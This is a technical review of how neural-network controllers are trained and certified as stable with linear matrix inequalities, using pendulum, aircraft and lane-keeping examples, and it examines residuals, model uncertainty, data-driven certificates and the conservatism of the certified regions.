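The vehicle model has four states: the distance from the lane edge (limited to ±2 m), its rate of change (±5 m/s), the heading angle relative to the road (±1 radian) and its rate of change (±5 radians per second). When Yin and colleagues raised the weight η₂ from 100 to 500, det Q₁ rose from 543 to 663. The volume of the ellipsoidal region is proportional to the square root of det Q₁, so the region grew by about 10%. The largest ellipsoid within the limits has det Q₁ = 2² · 5² · 1² · 5² = 2,500, so the two regions have 47% and 51% of its volume.

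The loss of fidelity to the expert is harder to judge. In simulation, the network with η₂ = 100 follows the expert's states and steering angles more closely than the one with η₂ = 500, but Yin and colleagues report neither the imitation losses nor the distances between trajectories. They also show one run for each setting. Because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, a 10% difference between single runs might not recur.

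The expert limits the steering angle, but the networks apparently don't, since Yin and colleagues do not report adding a tanh output layer. The certificate therefore assumes the wheels turn to whatever angle the network outputs.

The networks run thirty times faster than explicit MPC, and an unconstrained network of the same size would be as fast, because the stability constraint adds computation only during training. The gain is larger when the expert has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, as MPC does in *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs*. There, the network cut the average evaluation time by about three orders of magnitude.

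### What a residual of 0.17 means

The residual matters because the LMI certifies LQ⁻¹, not the network's own matrix f(N). Spread evenly over the 462 entries of the pendulum's matrix, a residual of 0.17 would be about 0.008 in each, but it could also be concentrated in one entry. If the certified controller applies 0.84 newton-metres per radian of tilt and the network applies 0.17 less, the resulting 0.67 is too little to hold the pendulum up. The same error is harmless if the certified controller applies 2.2. Yin and colleagues don't report which entries contain the error.

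The residual in the table also differs from the quantity that the algorithm tests before stopping, ‖f(N)Q − L‖. That expression multiplies the error by Q, so it depends on the units and size of the states. In the pendulum experiment, the velocity entry of Q₁ can be as large as 36, in which case an error of 0.01 in a velocity coefficient counts as 0.36. Yin and colleagues don't give their stopping tolerance. All four aircraft and vehicle runs ended at exactly 20 iterations, which suggests that they stopped after a fixed number of iterations rather than on meeting a tolerance.

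The one-state plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u shows what can happen. Let the controller be u = −k tanh(x) with the sector [0.5, 1], which is valid for |x| ≤ 1.915. The LMI has a solution for k between 0.4 and 2.2. If the certificate is for one value of k and the network has another, the residual is 0.79 times the difference, so a residual of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of 0.215. Suppose the network's k is too small by that amount:

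- If the certificate is for k = 0.8, the network has k = 0.585. It is still in the certified range, and every start within ±1.915 returns to zero.
- If the certificate is for k = 0.5, the network has k = 0.285. The region of attraction ends at ±1.18, so a start at 1.5 diverges despite the certificate.
- If the certificate is for k = 0.41, the network has k = 0.195. The state grows even near zero, and there is no region of attraction.

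### When the slack is enough

A strict LMI leaves some room for error, and one can calculate how much. Let S be the block-diagonal matrix diag(P, Λ), and let T̂ be the closed-loop matrix T built from LQ⁻¹ instead of f(N). The LMI holds exactly when the matrix S^(1/2) T̂ S^(−1/2) has norm r < 1, where the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With E = f(N) − LQ⁻¹, replacing LQ⁻¹ by the network's own matrix adds S^(1/2) diag(B, I) E S^(−1/2). By the triangle inequality, the certificate still holds if

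‖S^(1/2) diag(B, I) E S^(−1/2)‖ < 1 − r

The right side of the condition is the slack. The left side is the residual weighted by the plant and the certificate, and the unweighted figures in the table don't determine this weighted value. The condition also requires f(N) to use the sector bounds of the final weights.

For the one-state plant with a certificate for k = 0.8, P = 1 and Λ = 0.2, the norm r is 0.839 and the slack is 0.161. The weighted residual is 0.935 times the error in k, so the certificate remains valid for any error below 0.17. This bound is conservative because the triangle inequality allows for an error in the worst direction. One can avoid this by putting the network's own matrix into the LMI and either checking the eigenvalues with the old P and Λ or letting the solver choose new ones.

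| Check | Values of k that pass |
|---|---|
| Compare the weighted residual with the slack | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Old P and Λ, actual weights | 0.45 to 1.77 |
| New P and Λ, actual weights | 0.40 to 2.20 |

The network with k = 0.585 fails the first check and passes the other two. A network with k = 0.42 passes only the last. So when the residual exceeds the slack, the certificate from training doesn't establish stability, but the network may still have a different certificate that does.

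Training can also build in a margin for error by requiring V to fall at a minimum rate instead of just falling, as the reaction–diffusion method does. If the state of the one-state plant has to shrink by at least 5% a step, the smallest k that satisfies the LMI rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and a network that falls short of 0.5 by less than 0.1 is still stable over the whole interval. However, the copy may have to depart further from its expert.

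### Solving the LMI again with the weights fixed

The reliable remedy is to treat the finished network as a given controller and analyse it from the beginning:

1. Freeze the weights.
2. Propagate the state limits through the network to get new activation intervals and sector bounds.
3. Build the decrease inequality from the actual weights and solve it for P and the multipliers, together with the containment inequality.
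4. Take the ellipsoid from the new P and discard the one from training.

If step 3 has a solution, the theorem applies to the network as it is, regardless of the ADMM residual or whether ADMM converged. Step 2 replaces sector bounds that the last weight update may have made too narrow.

Certifying a network with fixed weights is also a much smaller problem than the certificate update solved during training. For the vehicle, the update has 534 unknowns, 504 of them in L. The fixed-weight problem has 30, of which 10 are in P and 20 are multipliers.

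If step 3 has no solution, the network may still be stable. One can tighten the state limits, which narrows the sectors, and try again for a smaller region. Otherwise, one has to continue training, perhaps with a heavier penalty on the mismatch.

The new ellipsoid depends on the objective, so it can differ from the old one even when nothing is wrong. In their earlier analysis of given networks, Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of P because minimising log det P, which would maximise the volume directly, is not a convex problem. The reaction–diffusion method keeps Q and L as the unknowns, so it can maximise log det Q₁, which is a convex problem.

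Yin and colleagues don't state how they computed the plotted regions, so it is unclear whether they analysed their trained networks in this way. They could have, since the theorem comes from their own earlier paper. They report the size of the vehicle regions as det Q₁, and Q₁ is a training variable, which suggests that the ellipsoids come straight from the last certificate update, though a new analysis could use the same symbol. Yin's doctoral thesis, *Robustness in Nonlinear and Learning Based Control* (2021), repeats the pendulum and aircraft experiments with the same settings and residual, and doesn't explain the regions either. Until someone repeats the analysis with the trained weights, the published ellipsoids are best read as estimates, not as certified regions.

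The doubt is most serious for the pendulum, which falls over without control and has the largest reported residual. The aircraft has no residual to examine, but its plant is stable. The most doubtful claim there is that the state stays within its limits.

In later work, the reaction–diffusion method repeats the analysis before it accepts a controller, while Kamal and colleagues plan to simulate the full nonlinear microgrid after training their wind-turbine controllers. Unlike solving the LMI again, simulation can reveal errors in the simplified model used for training. But it covers only the simulated disturbances, so it can't prove that the certificate holds for the trained weights.

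### Solver tolerance

Even with fixed weights, a solver works in floating-point arithmetic, so it satisfies an LMI only up to a small tolerance. It also can't impose a strict inequality directly. To get around this, Yin and colleagues suggest in their analysis paper either requiring the matrix to be at most −εI, with ε = 10⁻⁶, or solving the problem with "≤ 0" and checking afterwards whether the constraint is active, meaning that the solution lies on the boundary.

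A fixed ε makes the size limit on the ellipsoid depend on the units of the states. Requiring the matrix to be at most −εI means that V falls by at least ε‖x‖² per step. V can't fall by more than its own value, so P can't be smaller than ε in any direction. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the ellipsoid can't extend further than 1,000 units from the equilibrium. That limit doesn't matter for a pendulum angle in radians, but it would for a position in millimetres. Rescaling the states so that their limits are close to 1 avoids the problem.

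The simplest safeguard is to put the solver's P and multipliers back into the inequalities and compute the eigenvalues. In the one-neuron example u = −0.8 tanh(x) with P = 1 and λ = 1, the largest eigenvalue is −0.29, and rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁵ can't change its sign. If the largest eigenvalue is around −10⁻¹², the sign is in doubt, and one can shrink the interval slightly to gain a margin or repeat the check in exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic works because a computer stores P, the multipliers and the weights as fractions. The slopes of tanh aren't fractions, but rounding them outwards widens the sectors slightly and keeps them valid.

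## Does the certificate hold when the real system differs from its linear model?

The pendulum certificate from the imitation-learning experiment proves stability for a linear model. Gravity tips a pendulum over with a torque proportional to sin θ, where θ is the tilt angle, but the model replaces sin θ with θ. The two agree to within 1% up to a tilt of about 0.24 radians. Yin and colleagues set the tilt limit at 2.5 radians, where sin θ is 0.60. At that angle, the gravitational torque is 1.84 newton-metres in the model and 0.44 in a real pendulum.

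Overestimating gravity can invalidate the proof, which requires that the state never leave the ellipse. A controller that barely balances the model's gravity pushes too hard against real gravity, which is weaker. Take the linear controller u = −0.84θ and the ellipse 36θ² + 1.2θω + 6.25ω² ≤ 224.6, which nearly fills the limits. In the linear model, no trajectory leaves this ellipse. With sin θ in place of θ, a pendulum at θ = 2.45 and ω = −1.2, where the expression is 221.6, moves in one step to a state where it is 225.5, outside the ellipse. The pendulum still comes upright because the controller has unlimited torque, but the proof no longer applies. The semidefinite program does not account for this because it contains only the linear model.

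### Putting the unknown part in a block

The remedy is to split the plant into a linear part and a block Δ that holds everything else, as Havens and Hu did for linear copies:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁q + B₂u

p = Cx + D₁q + D₂u, with q = Δ(p)

The block can represent a known nonlinear function, an unknown parameter, a time delay or dynamics that the model leaves out. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that practical loops contain actuator uncertainty and modelling error as well as the network.

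For the pendulum, p is the tilt θ and q = Δ(θ) = θ − sin θ. The velocity equation becomes ω⁺ = 0.392θ + 0.733ω + 0.533u − 0.392q, which reproduces the sine term exactly. The analysis then replaces the formula for Δ with an inequality that Δ satisfies. For |θ| ≤ 0.73, q lies between 0 and 0.087θ, so Δ is in the sector [0, 0.087]. The proof will cover any gravitational torque between 91.3% and 100% of the linear model's, even if the percentage changes from step to step. For |θ| ≤ 2.5 the sector would be [0, 0.76], a much looser bound.

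Some uncertainties satisfy an inequality only when it is summed over time. Suppose an actuator adds a tenth of the previous command to the current one, so that the added term is q(k) = 0.1p(k−1). If the command drops to zero, q stays nonzero for one more step, so no multiple of p bounds q at every step. But if the actuator starts at rest, the sum of 0.01p² − q² from step 0 to step N is never negative, because each q² equals 0.01 times the previous step's p², which is already in the sum.

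An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) generalises this sum. It passes p and q through a linear filter, which has its own state ψ, starting at zero, and an output r. For some symmetric matrix M, it then requires

Σ r(k)ᵀM r(k) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N, for every N

The filter exists only in the analysis. It can compare consecutive steps or give more weight to fast signals than to slow ones. Control theorists call the constraint a hard IQC because it holds for every finite N, whereas a soft IQC holds only for the infinite sum.

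### The robust stability condition

Yin and colleagues add the filter's state to the plant's, which gives the extended state ζ = (x, ψ) with

ζ⁺ = Aₑζ + Bₑ[q; u] and r = Cₑζ + Dₑ[q; u]

The robust condition is the earlier decrease inequality for this larger system plus one term for the uncertainty:

R_Vᵀ[AₑᵀPAₑ − P, AₑᵀPBₑ; BₑᵀPAₑ, BₑᵀPBₑ]R_V + R_φᵀ[−2DαDβΛ, (Dα + Dβ)Λ; (Dα + Dβ)Λ, −2Λ]R_φ + R_Vᵀ[Cₑ, Dₑ]ᵀM[Cₑ, Dₑ]R_V ≺ 0

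R_V now maps (ζ, w, q) to (ζ, q, u), and R_φ maps the same vector to (v, w). With the network's weights fixed, the inequality is linear in P, Λ and M, so the solver can also choose M from any set described by LMIs. The only change to the containment inequality is added zeros in the columns for ψ.

The proof changes in one respect, because V no longer has to fall at every step. Adding up the inequality from step 0 to step N gives

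V(ζ(N+1)) ≤ V(ζ(0)) − ε Σ‖ζ(k)‖²

The state therefore never leaves the ellipsoid, and since the sum on the right can't exceed V(ζ(0))/ε, the state converges to zero. This argument needs a hard IQC because, with a soft one, the partial sums could be negative, so V could rise above 1 and the state could enter a region where the activations' sector bounds fail. Because the filter starts at zero, the certified region is the slice of the ellipsoid with ψ = 0.

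In the one-state example, suppose the plant is really x⁺ = (1.2 + δ)x + u, where δ is unknown, can change at every step and is at most 0.1 in size. Then p = x and q = δx, and the constraint 0.01x² − q² ≥ 0 needs no filter. With u = −0.8 tanh(x), the sector [0.5, 1], P = 1, λ = 1.44 and a multiplier of 9 on the new constraint, the matrix for (x, w, q) is

[−0.91, 1.2, 1.2; 1.2, −2.24, −0.8; 1.2, −0.8, −8]

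which is negative definite. Stability therefore holds for every such δ. The certified region shrinks as the allowed error grows:

| Largest allowed size of δ | Certified region approaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.00 |
| 0.1 | ±2.64 |
| 0.2 | ±1.915 |
| 0.4 | ±1.03 |
| 0.6 | none |

In this example, any certificate that allows for δ must cover a smaller region, because each edge in the table is also the true edge of the region of attraction when δ stays at its upper limit.

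### The pendulum with its sine and torque limit

Yin and colleagues applied the condition to a pendulum with the same mass, length and friction as in the imitation experiment. They kept the sine term in its dynamics and limited the torque to 0.7 newton-metres. The controller had two layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases. They trained it by policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that tries random variations of each action and shifts the policy towards those that earned more reward. After training, they removed the randomness and used the average action.

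The analysis bounds each nonlinear part separately. For θ − sin θ it uses the sector [0, 0.087] and an IQC that links consecutive steps, which holds because the function's slope stays between 0 and 0.2548. Requiring the first-layer inputs to stay within ±δᵥ = ±0.1 fixes the sectors of all 64 neurons and the largest torque ū that the network can output. The torque limit then lies in the sector [0.7/ū, 1], which would be [0.5, 1] for a network that could output at most 1.4 newton-metres. The resulting ellipse fits inside the strip |θ| ≤ 0.73 and the strips for the first-layer inputs.

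The certificate therefore covers tilts of at most 0.73 radians (42 degrees), compared with 2.5 radians (143 degrees) in the imitation experiment. The two networks differ, so the ratio of these angles doesn't isolate the effect of the sine. But only the smaller angle applies to a pendulum with a real motor.

The torque limit rules out a region of 2.5 radians (143 degrees) in any case. Gravity exerts up to 0.736 newton-metres on this pendulum, and between 72 and 108 degrees it exceeds the motor's limit of 0.7. If the pendulum starts at rest at 143 degrees and the motor pushes towards upright at full torque, the pendulum rises to 108 degrees and stops, because friction keeps it from swinging through. The imitation experiment reports no torque limit, so this doesn't contradict its linear analysis, but the result of that analysis would not hold for a motor with this limit.

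How much the enclosure shrinks the certified region depends on what goes into the block. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) analysed a similar pendulum whose motor torque could be off by up to 25%. With sectors around the sine, the torque limit and the uncertainty, the LMI certified an area of 0.80 in the plane of angle and velocity. They then checked the same controller and quadratic function with software that evaluates the sine and the torque limit directly and uses a quadratic constraint only for the torque uncertainty. The certified area rose to 6.0, although the computation took 21 minutes instead of two seconds. Most of the loss therefore came from putting sectors around the sine and the torque limit, which are known functions.

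### Which uncertainties fit the training condition

Yin and colleagues leave model uncertainty out of their imitation method and say that a convex condition can handle only limited types of uncertainty. The obstacle is a square with a minus sign, the same one that the loop transformation removed for the neurons. The term rᵀMr contains the square of p, and p can depend on the unknown weights through u.

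Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, turn this into explicit requirements for a related class of controllers. The block of M that multiplies p must be positive semidefinite. Unmodelled linear dynamics with a bounded gain, multiplication by an unknown number and nonlinearities in the sector [0, 1] all meet this requirement. The pendulum's sector [0, 0.087] also does, because its p² term is zero. A sector such as [0.2, 1] contributes −0.4p² and fails, unless a loop transformation first moves its middle line into the linear plant, as for a neuron.

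The filter also has to split into one part for p and another for q, each with a stable inverse. Absorbing both parts into the plant then leaves a constraint that needs no filter. The slope constraint in the pendulum analysis mixes p and q, so it doesn't have this form. The theorem also fixes M for the plant's uncertainty before the search begins, whereas the solver can choose the multipliers for the network's neurons.

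The simplest bound, |q| ≤ γ|p|, avoids this last restriction in the formulation of Yin and colleagues. A transformed neuron satisfies the same inequality without the factor γ, |z| ≤ |v|, so one can add the uncertainty to the training LMI as if it were another neuron, with the inverse of its multiplier as another diagonal entry of Q₂. The one-state plant with unknown δ is an example.

A poor choice of M can exclude good networks. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) learn M during training. They first solve the LMI for a range of convergence rates, then train the weights of an average of these solutions. The average is always a solution too. They tested the method on observers, which estimate a plant's state from measurements. It fitted the data better than a fixed M did. The method guarantees that the estimate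 converges, but not that a control loop is stable.

### Plants known only from data

If A and B are unknown, one can estimate them from recordings and put the estimation error into Δ. Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, skip the estimate. They assume a linear plant and a network with known weights, and put T recorded steps into three matrices: X₋ holds the states, U₋ the inputs and X₊ the next states. Because the plant is linear, a weighted combination of recorded steps is another possible step. If x = X₋g and u = U₋g for some list of weights g, then x⁺ = X₊g, and

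V(x⁺) − V(x) = gᵀ(X₊ᵀPX₊ − X₋ᵀPX₋)g

A and B have disappeared. Rewriting the neurons' constraints in terms of g gives an LMI with the same size and unknowns as before.

The theorem requires T = n + m steps, where n is the number of states and m the number of inputs, and the stacked matrix [X₋; U₋] must be invertible. Two steps are enough for the one-state plant. Starting from x = 1, the input u = −0.5 gives a next state of 0.7, and u = 0 then gives 0.84. Only the coefficients 1.2 and 1 fit both steps. Noiseless data that meet this condition always determine A and B, so identifying the plant first would prove everything the direct method does.

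The data can be hard to collect, even though few samples are needed. If the controller is u = −0.5x during recording, every input is −0.5 times the state and the matrix isn't invertible. The plant x⁺ = 0.7x, which ignores its input, would fit the recordings equally well. With a tanh controller, the inputs can still be almost proportional to the state. If u = −0.8 tanh(x) runs the plant from x = 0.1, the determinant of the matrix is about −0.000009, and an error of 0.0001 in the last recorded state would change the estimated coefficient 1.2 by about 0.9. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that data from the closed loop may not meet their condition. Inputs chosen to meet it, with the network disconnected, do so, but an unstable plant may not be able to run that way for long.

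If the recordings contain noise e, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bu + e, many pairs (A, B) are consistent with them. Zhang and colleagues assume a bound on the total size of the noise and derive a larger LMI, with one more unknown and 2n more rows, that proves stability for all of these pairs at once.

They tested both conditions on a linearised pendulum with the reinforcement-learned network and the 0.7 newton-metre limit, using three recorded steps. The certified area was 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it, a loss of about a fifth from very little noise. The sum of squared errors was bounded by 5 × 10⁻⁷, so no single error could exceed about 0.0007 radians or radians per second. The theorem uses exactly n + m steps, so recording for longer can't reduce the uncertainty. They leave the use of longer recordings to future work.

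The method still assumes that the plant is linear. On a real pendulum, the difference between θ and sin θ would act as noise in the recordings. At a tilt of 0.22 radians, this difference changes the next velocity by 0.0007, which uses up the entire noise allowance in one step.

Other work relaxes different assumptions. *Data-Driven Stability and Performance Analysis of Lurye Systems* (2026) treats a linear plant in a loop with any nonlinearity that satisfies a known quadratic constraint. One of its two conditions needs only inputs and outputs, not the full state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) allows nonlinear plants, trains the controller and the Lyapunov function as two neural networks, and covers all plants consistent with noisy data. Its condition must hold separately at every state in the region, so it isn't a single LMI.

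### Bilinear plants

In a bilinear plant, the state and the input multiply each other, as in x⁺ = 1.2x + u + 0.1xu. The product q = xu also fits in a block, because |q| ≤ 1.915|u| as long as |x| ≤ 1.915. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) applies this idea to plants whose model contains neural networks, for example because engineers learned the model from data. The networks' weights are fixed, and solving LMIs gives both the controller and a certified region.

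Their controller isn't a network that imitates an expert, so the result extends the class of plants rather than the training method. The only test has four states and two small ReLU networks. They describe the allowed states as a ball of radius 0.08, but the ellipsoid they report is too large to fit inside it, so 0.08 may be the square of the radius.

### Wrong bounds, sensor errors and time between samples

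A robust certificate's guarantee applies only if Δ satisfies the assumed bound. Suppose an engineer assumes that δ is at most 0.1 in the one-state plant and certifies starting states up to ±2.6. If δ is really 0.3, the region of attraction ends at ±1.43, and a trajectory starting at 2 diverges. Solving the LMI can't reveal this error, because the bound is an input to it. A recorded step that violates the bound disproves it, but no finite recording can confirm that the bound holds for all future steps.

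The theorem also requires Δ(0) = 0, so that the uncertainty has no effect at equilibrium. That excludes steady wind, a slope in the road and a sensor with a constant offset. If the one-state controller reads x + 0.1 instead of x, it applies −0.8 tanh(x + 0.1), and the state settles near −0.13 instead of zero. A sensor error proportional to the reading is zero when the reading is zero, so it would fit in a block at the network's input. Disturbances that don't vanish at equilibrium need a different guarantee, such as a limit on how far they can push the state.

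Sensor errors can also corrupt the data used to compute a certificate. Zhang and colleagues assume that e disturbs the plant and that the recorded states are exact. *One Equation to Rule Them All* (2025) considers linear feedback designed from inexact state measurements, and its method needs a more conservative LMI.

The certificate also covers the state only at the samples, which are 0.02 seconds apart. Between samples, the plant responds to a constant input without feedback. For a linear plant, the state between samples can't exceed a fixed multiple of its size at the last sample, so convergence at the samples implies convergence at all times. *SafEDMD* (2024) proves this step for nonlinear plants, provided that the solutions stay bounded between samples. State limits that hold at the samples may not hold between them, because a trajectory can cross a limit after one sample and return before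 the next.

The discrete-time model can itself be inaccurate. Yin and colleagues compute the pendulum's matrices by assuming that the rates of change at the start of each step stay constant throughout it. In their model, one newton-metre of torque adds 0.533 radians per second to the velocity in a step. Solving the linear equations exactly gives 0.469, so the model overstates the motor's effect by 14%. This mismatch is easy to avoid, because computing the exact matrices for a linear plant is standard.

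Late updates are harder to rule out. Near zero, the certified controller u = −2 tanh(x) multiplies the state of the one-state plant by −0.8 at each step. If a slow processor holds each input for two steps, the loop multiplies the state by −2.96 every two steps and diverges. *Is Data All That Matters?* (2024) gives stability conditions for linear feedback on an uncertain plant when the time between samples varies up to a known maximum. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (2025) gives a similar analysis for neural networks with irregular sampling.

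## How much of the truly stable region does the certificate miss?

For x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.8 tanh(x), the certificate can cover the whole region of attraction, which extends to ±4.00. With more neurons or states, the certified region is usually smaller than the true one, even if the linear model is exact. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, point out that deciding whether a loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron. Unless P = NP, any efficient test that never certifies an unstable loop must therefore fail to certify some stable ones.

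The condition of Yin and colleagues misses part of the truly stable region for four reasons. Its sector bounds treat neurons as independent, its interval bounds widen from layer to layer, it uses a single quadratic Lyapunov function for the whole region, and the engineer has to choose the half-width v̄ of the first-layer intervals in advance.

### Neurons that cancel each other

The controller −0.8 tanh(x) can also be written as −2 tanh(x) + 1.2 tanh(x), which is a network with two neurons that both take x as input and have output weights −2 and 1.2. It computes the same function, so its region of attraction still ends at ±4.00.

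The sector bounds, however, let each neuron's output vary independently between αx and x, where α is the lower slope. With α = 0.5 and x = 1, the bounds allow outputs of 0.5 and 1, which give a next state of 1.2 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.4. In the real network both outputs are 0.762, and the next state is 0.59. The worst next state the bounds allow is (2.4 − 2α)x, which is smaller than x only if α is above 0.7. Since α = tanh(v̄)/v̄ falls to 0.7 at v̄ ≈ 1.18, the certificate covers at most |x| ≤ 1.18, less than a third of the true region.

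The certificate misses more of the stable region when the weights are larger. For −10.8 tanh(x) + 10 tanh(x), the certified limit is about ±0.42. Plain imitation learning doesn't prevent such cancellation, because its training loss depends only on the network's output.

The remedy is a constraint that links the two neurons. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so if one neuron's input exceeds another's, its output exceeds the other's by at most the same amount and never falls below it:

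(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0

When the inputs are equal, this becomes −(w₁ − w₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the outputs to be equal. Take P = 1, a multiplier of 1 on the first neuron's sector [0.5, 1], none on the second's, and 6 on the link. The decrease inequality for (x, w₁, w₂) then has the matrix

[−0.56, −0.9, 1.44; −0.9, −4, 3.6; 1.44, 3.6, −4.56]

which is negative definite. Scaling P and the multipliers down together certifies |x| ≤ 1.915, as for the single neuron. With a large enough multiplier on the link, any interval short of ±4.00 works again, so the loss disappears.

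The solver can link every pair of neurons in the network by using a full matrix of multipliers in place of the diagonal Λ. The constraints are valid if every off-diagonal entry is zero or negative and every row and column sum is zero or positive. Control theorists call such matrices doubly hyperdominant, and they call the constraints "repeated slope-restricted".

All the linked neurons must have the same activation curve, measured from the same point on it. A network without biases meets this requirement because every neuron has zero input at equilibrium. With biases, one can link only neurons whose equilibrium inputs are equal. The counterexample of Pauli and colleagues has equilibrium inputs of 0 and 2, so it violates this requirement.

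### Intervals that widen with depth

Interval bound propagation also treats the neurons in a layer as independent, and the effect accumulates with depth. If every neuron after the first layer has ten incoming weights of size 0.3, five positive and five negative, the width of each neuron's interval is three times the largest output of the previous layer.

| Layer | Input interval | Lower slope of tanh |
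|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.10 | 0.997 |
| 2 | ±0.30 | 0.971 |
| 3 | ±0.87 | 0.806 |
| 4 | ±2.11 | 0.461 |

If all the first-layer neurons had the same input, the positive and negative weights would cancel and every later input would be zero. A trained network lies somewhere between these extremes, and constant bounds don't show where.

The engineer can tighten the later sectors only by shrinking the first interval. To give the fourth layer a lower slope bound of 0.806, the first-layer inputs would have to stay within about ±0.033, which would make the certified region at most a third as wide along every first-layer weight vector. Yin and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers, so they propagate the intervals only once.

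### One ellipsoid for the whole region

A quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx takes the same value at x and −x, so the certified region is symmetric about the equilibrium, though the region of attraction may not be. With the biased controller u = −2(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(1)), the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u returns to zero from every state between −17.6 and 2.36. A symmetric interval inside this region can extend at most 2.36 to either side, so it covers less than a quarter of the region. A better description of tanh wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the symmetry of V.

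With several state variables, an ellipsoid can also be the wrong shape even for a symmetric region. Detailleur and colleagues use the plant x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1u, with u between −1 and 1. If x₂ reaches 2, even the strongest correction, u = −1, gives 1.05 · 2 − 0.1 = 2, so the state can't return to the origin. A suitable controller could return every state with |x₂| below 2, however large x₁ is, and no ellipse can cover that infinite strip.

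### Choosing the first interval

Giving every first-layer neuron the same half-width δᵥ, as Yin and colleagues suggest, makes the slope bounds looser than necessary when the neurons have weights of different sizes. If two neurons have inputs x and 0.1x, then setting δᵥ = 2 gives both a lower slope of 0.48. But when the first input stays within its interval, the second stays within ±0.2, where the lower slope is 0.99.

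Solving the semidefinite program a second time can recover some of this loss. The largest input to first-layer neuron i inside the ellipsoid is √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), where Wᵢ is the neuron's row of weights. One can use these values as the new half-widths, propagate them through the network and solve again. Every sector is now tighter or unchanged, so the old ellipsoid still satisfies both inequalities and the second solution is at least as good as the first.

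### Linking a neuron to its own past

Sector constraints also apply to each time step separately. A neuron with a constant input of 1 has a constant output, but the sector [0.5, 1] allows the output to alternate between 0.5 and 1. The certificate then has to rule out oscillations that the real network could never cause.

The off-by-one IQC rules this out. Let g = v − w be the part of the input that the neuron doesn't pass on. If the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, both w and g rise or stay constant when v rises. For every N, the neuron then satisfies

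Σ w(k)(g(k) − g(k−1)) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N, with g(−1) = 0

This follows from the plot of w against g. Because the curve never descends, each term is at least as large as the change in the area under the curve between g(k−1) and g(k). These changes add up to the area between 0 and g(N), which is never negative. For the alternating output, the first two terms are 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and 1 · (−0.5) = −0.5. Their sum is negative, so the constraint excludes this behaviour at the second step.

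The constraint belongs to a family that George Zames and Peter Falb described in 1968. A Zames–Falb IQC can link any number of time steps, with the same sign rules that apply to links between neurons. The off-by-one version links only neighbouring steps, so its filter stores just one number per neuron, g(k−1). Yin and colleagues' version for neural networks uses the activation's slope range on its interval instead of 0 to 1. For tanh on ±0.6, that range is 0.71 to 1.

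### The uncertain vehicle

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of the off-by-one IQC on a lane-keeping task, with a car travelling at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h). The model has the same four states as in the imitation experiment, and the controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They trained the controller by policy gradient, drawing the road's curvature at random at every step, with bends as tight as a 200-metre radius. The steering angle saturates at 30 degrees.

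The analysis assumes a straight road and an actuator error, so the true steering angle is the saturated command plus the output of unknown linear dynamics with a gain of at most 0.1. A sector bound describes the saturation, and an IQC describes the unknown dynamics. Yin and colleagues solved the semidefinite program twice with δᵥ = 0.6, once with only local sector bounds for the neurons and once with the off-by-one IQC added. In the table, Pₓ is the part of P for the car's own states.

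| Result | Local sectors only | With off-by-one IQC |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of Pₓ (minimised) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| det(Pₓ⁻¹) | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest δᵥ with a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The determinant is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume, not to the volume itself as Yin and colleagues write. The volume therefore grew by a factor of about 1.85 rather than 3.4, which in four dimensions is an average of 17% in each direction.

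The last row may matter more. Without the IQC, the solver finds no certificate beyond δᵥ = 0.67, where the first-layer neurons have a lower slope of 0.87. With the IQC, it still succeeds at δᵥ = 1.4, where the lower slope is 0.63. This allows a much wider search for the best interval, but Yin and colleagues report the size of the region only at δᵥ = 0.6. They also compare one certificate with another, so their results don't measure how much of the true region remains uncertified.

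This requires one extra state for each neuron. The car has four states and the network has 64 neurons, so P grows from 4 to 68 rows, apart from any states that the filter for the actuator error adds. The number of unknowns in P rises from 10 to 2,346. Yin and colleagues note that the computation takes longer but give no times.

### Constraints that only ReLU satisfies

Slope constraints hold for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, so a certificate based on them must hold for all of those functions. A ReLU with input v and output w satisfies the more specific conditions w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0, which Nishinaka and colleagues combine across neurons.

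Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, found all the quadratic constraints that N ReLU neurons satisfy. A candidate constraint is a quadratic form in the neurons' inputs and outputs. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the absolute value of each input determines both that input and its output, so the form depends only on the N absolute values.

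Because sizes can't be negative, the form only needs to be non-negative for vectors with no negative entries. A matrix with this property is called copositive. For example, [0 1; 1 0] gives 2a₁a₂, which is non-negative when a₁ and a₂ are, even though the matrix isn't positive semidefinite. The constraint holds for ReLU exactly when the matrices for all 2ᴺ on–off patterns are copositive.

Only ReLU and its mirror image −max(0, −v) satisfy the complete set. Any quadratic constraint that holds for ReLU also holds for the mirror image, because quadratic forms don't change when every sign is reversed. No set of quadratic constraints on a single time step can therefore describe ReLU more tightly.

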